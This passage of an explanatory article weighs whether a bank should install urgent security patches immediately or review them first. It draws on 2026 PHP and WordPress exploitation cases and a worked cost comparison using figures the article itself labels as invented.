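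Most attacks failed. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the company's decoy servers by 28 October, of which two succeeded. Other defenders had recorded a success by 24 October, and attackers later compromised 24 firewalls belonging to real victims, according to Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026). A bank that took a day to test the fixes would therefore probably have been safe, but it could not have known that on 21 October.

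The gap can be short even when nothing leaks. In July 2026, attackers began using a flaw in WordPress, the website software, about 90 minutes after the patch came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). A patch shows attackers what was wrong, so they can start working on an attack as soon as it is released.

### Repair first or review first?

The case for automatic repair is that a day-long review is too slow for an attack that starts in 90 minutes. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) notes that WordPress acted on this view and forced automatic updates for the affected versions. Site owners could examine the change afterwards. UK regulators have also called for faster repair.

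A bank's staff also couldn't usefully review PHP's memory-handling code in a day. They could check that customers can still log in and make payments after the update, and they could automate much of that testing.

A bad fix can take down a service immediately, whereas the flaw it repairs might never have been exploited. For example, a patch could make the login server reject every customer on payday. Reversing the patch would restore the service but also bring back the flaw.

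PHP's own developers had this worry. They found the first signs of one flaw in 2024 and developed several possible fixes. Each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline. The team needed consensus and feared releasing the wrong fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation called the delay a structural failure. The developers had good reasons to be careful, but they didn't fix the flaw until attackers were trying to use it.

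A bank can roughly compare the risk of installing a faulty patch with the risk of waiting to review it. Suppose 2% of patches cause an outage costing £500,000, and a day's review would catch 70% of the bad ones. Reviewing a patch before installation then saves an average of £7,000. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, and each day of delay carries a 5% chance of a £2 million theft, waiting a day costs an average of £100,000, so the bank should install the patch at once. If nobody is exploiting the flaw and the daily chance is 0.1%, waiting costs an average of £2,000 and the review is worth it. These figures are invented, and a bank would find the chance of an attack the hardest to estimate.

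Some measures reduce both risks. The bank can install a patch on a few servers first and extend it to the rest if logins and payments still work. It can also use a temporary defence while it tests the full repair, although the defence can itself cause an outage. One stopgap suggested for the PHP flaws on 21 October was to block a common type of file upload. On a bank's servers, this would probably have stopped customers from sending the identity-document photograph required for account recovery. A PHP developer also warned that only the update would fix the problem.

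If a bank repairs first and reviews later, it has to make sure the review happens. Once a patch is in place and customers are not complaining, nobody has much reason to go back to it. The system that installs the patch should open a review task with a named reviewer and a deadline, and alert someone more senior if the reviewer misses it.
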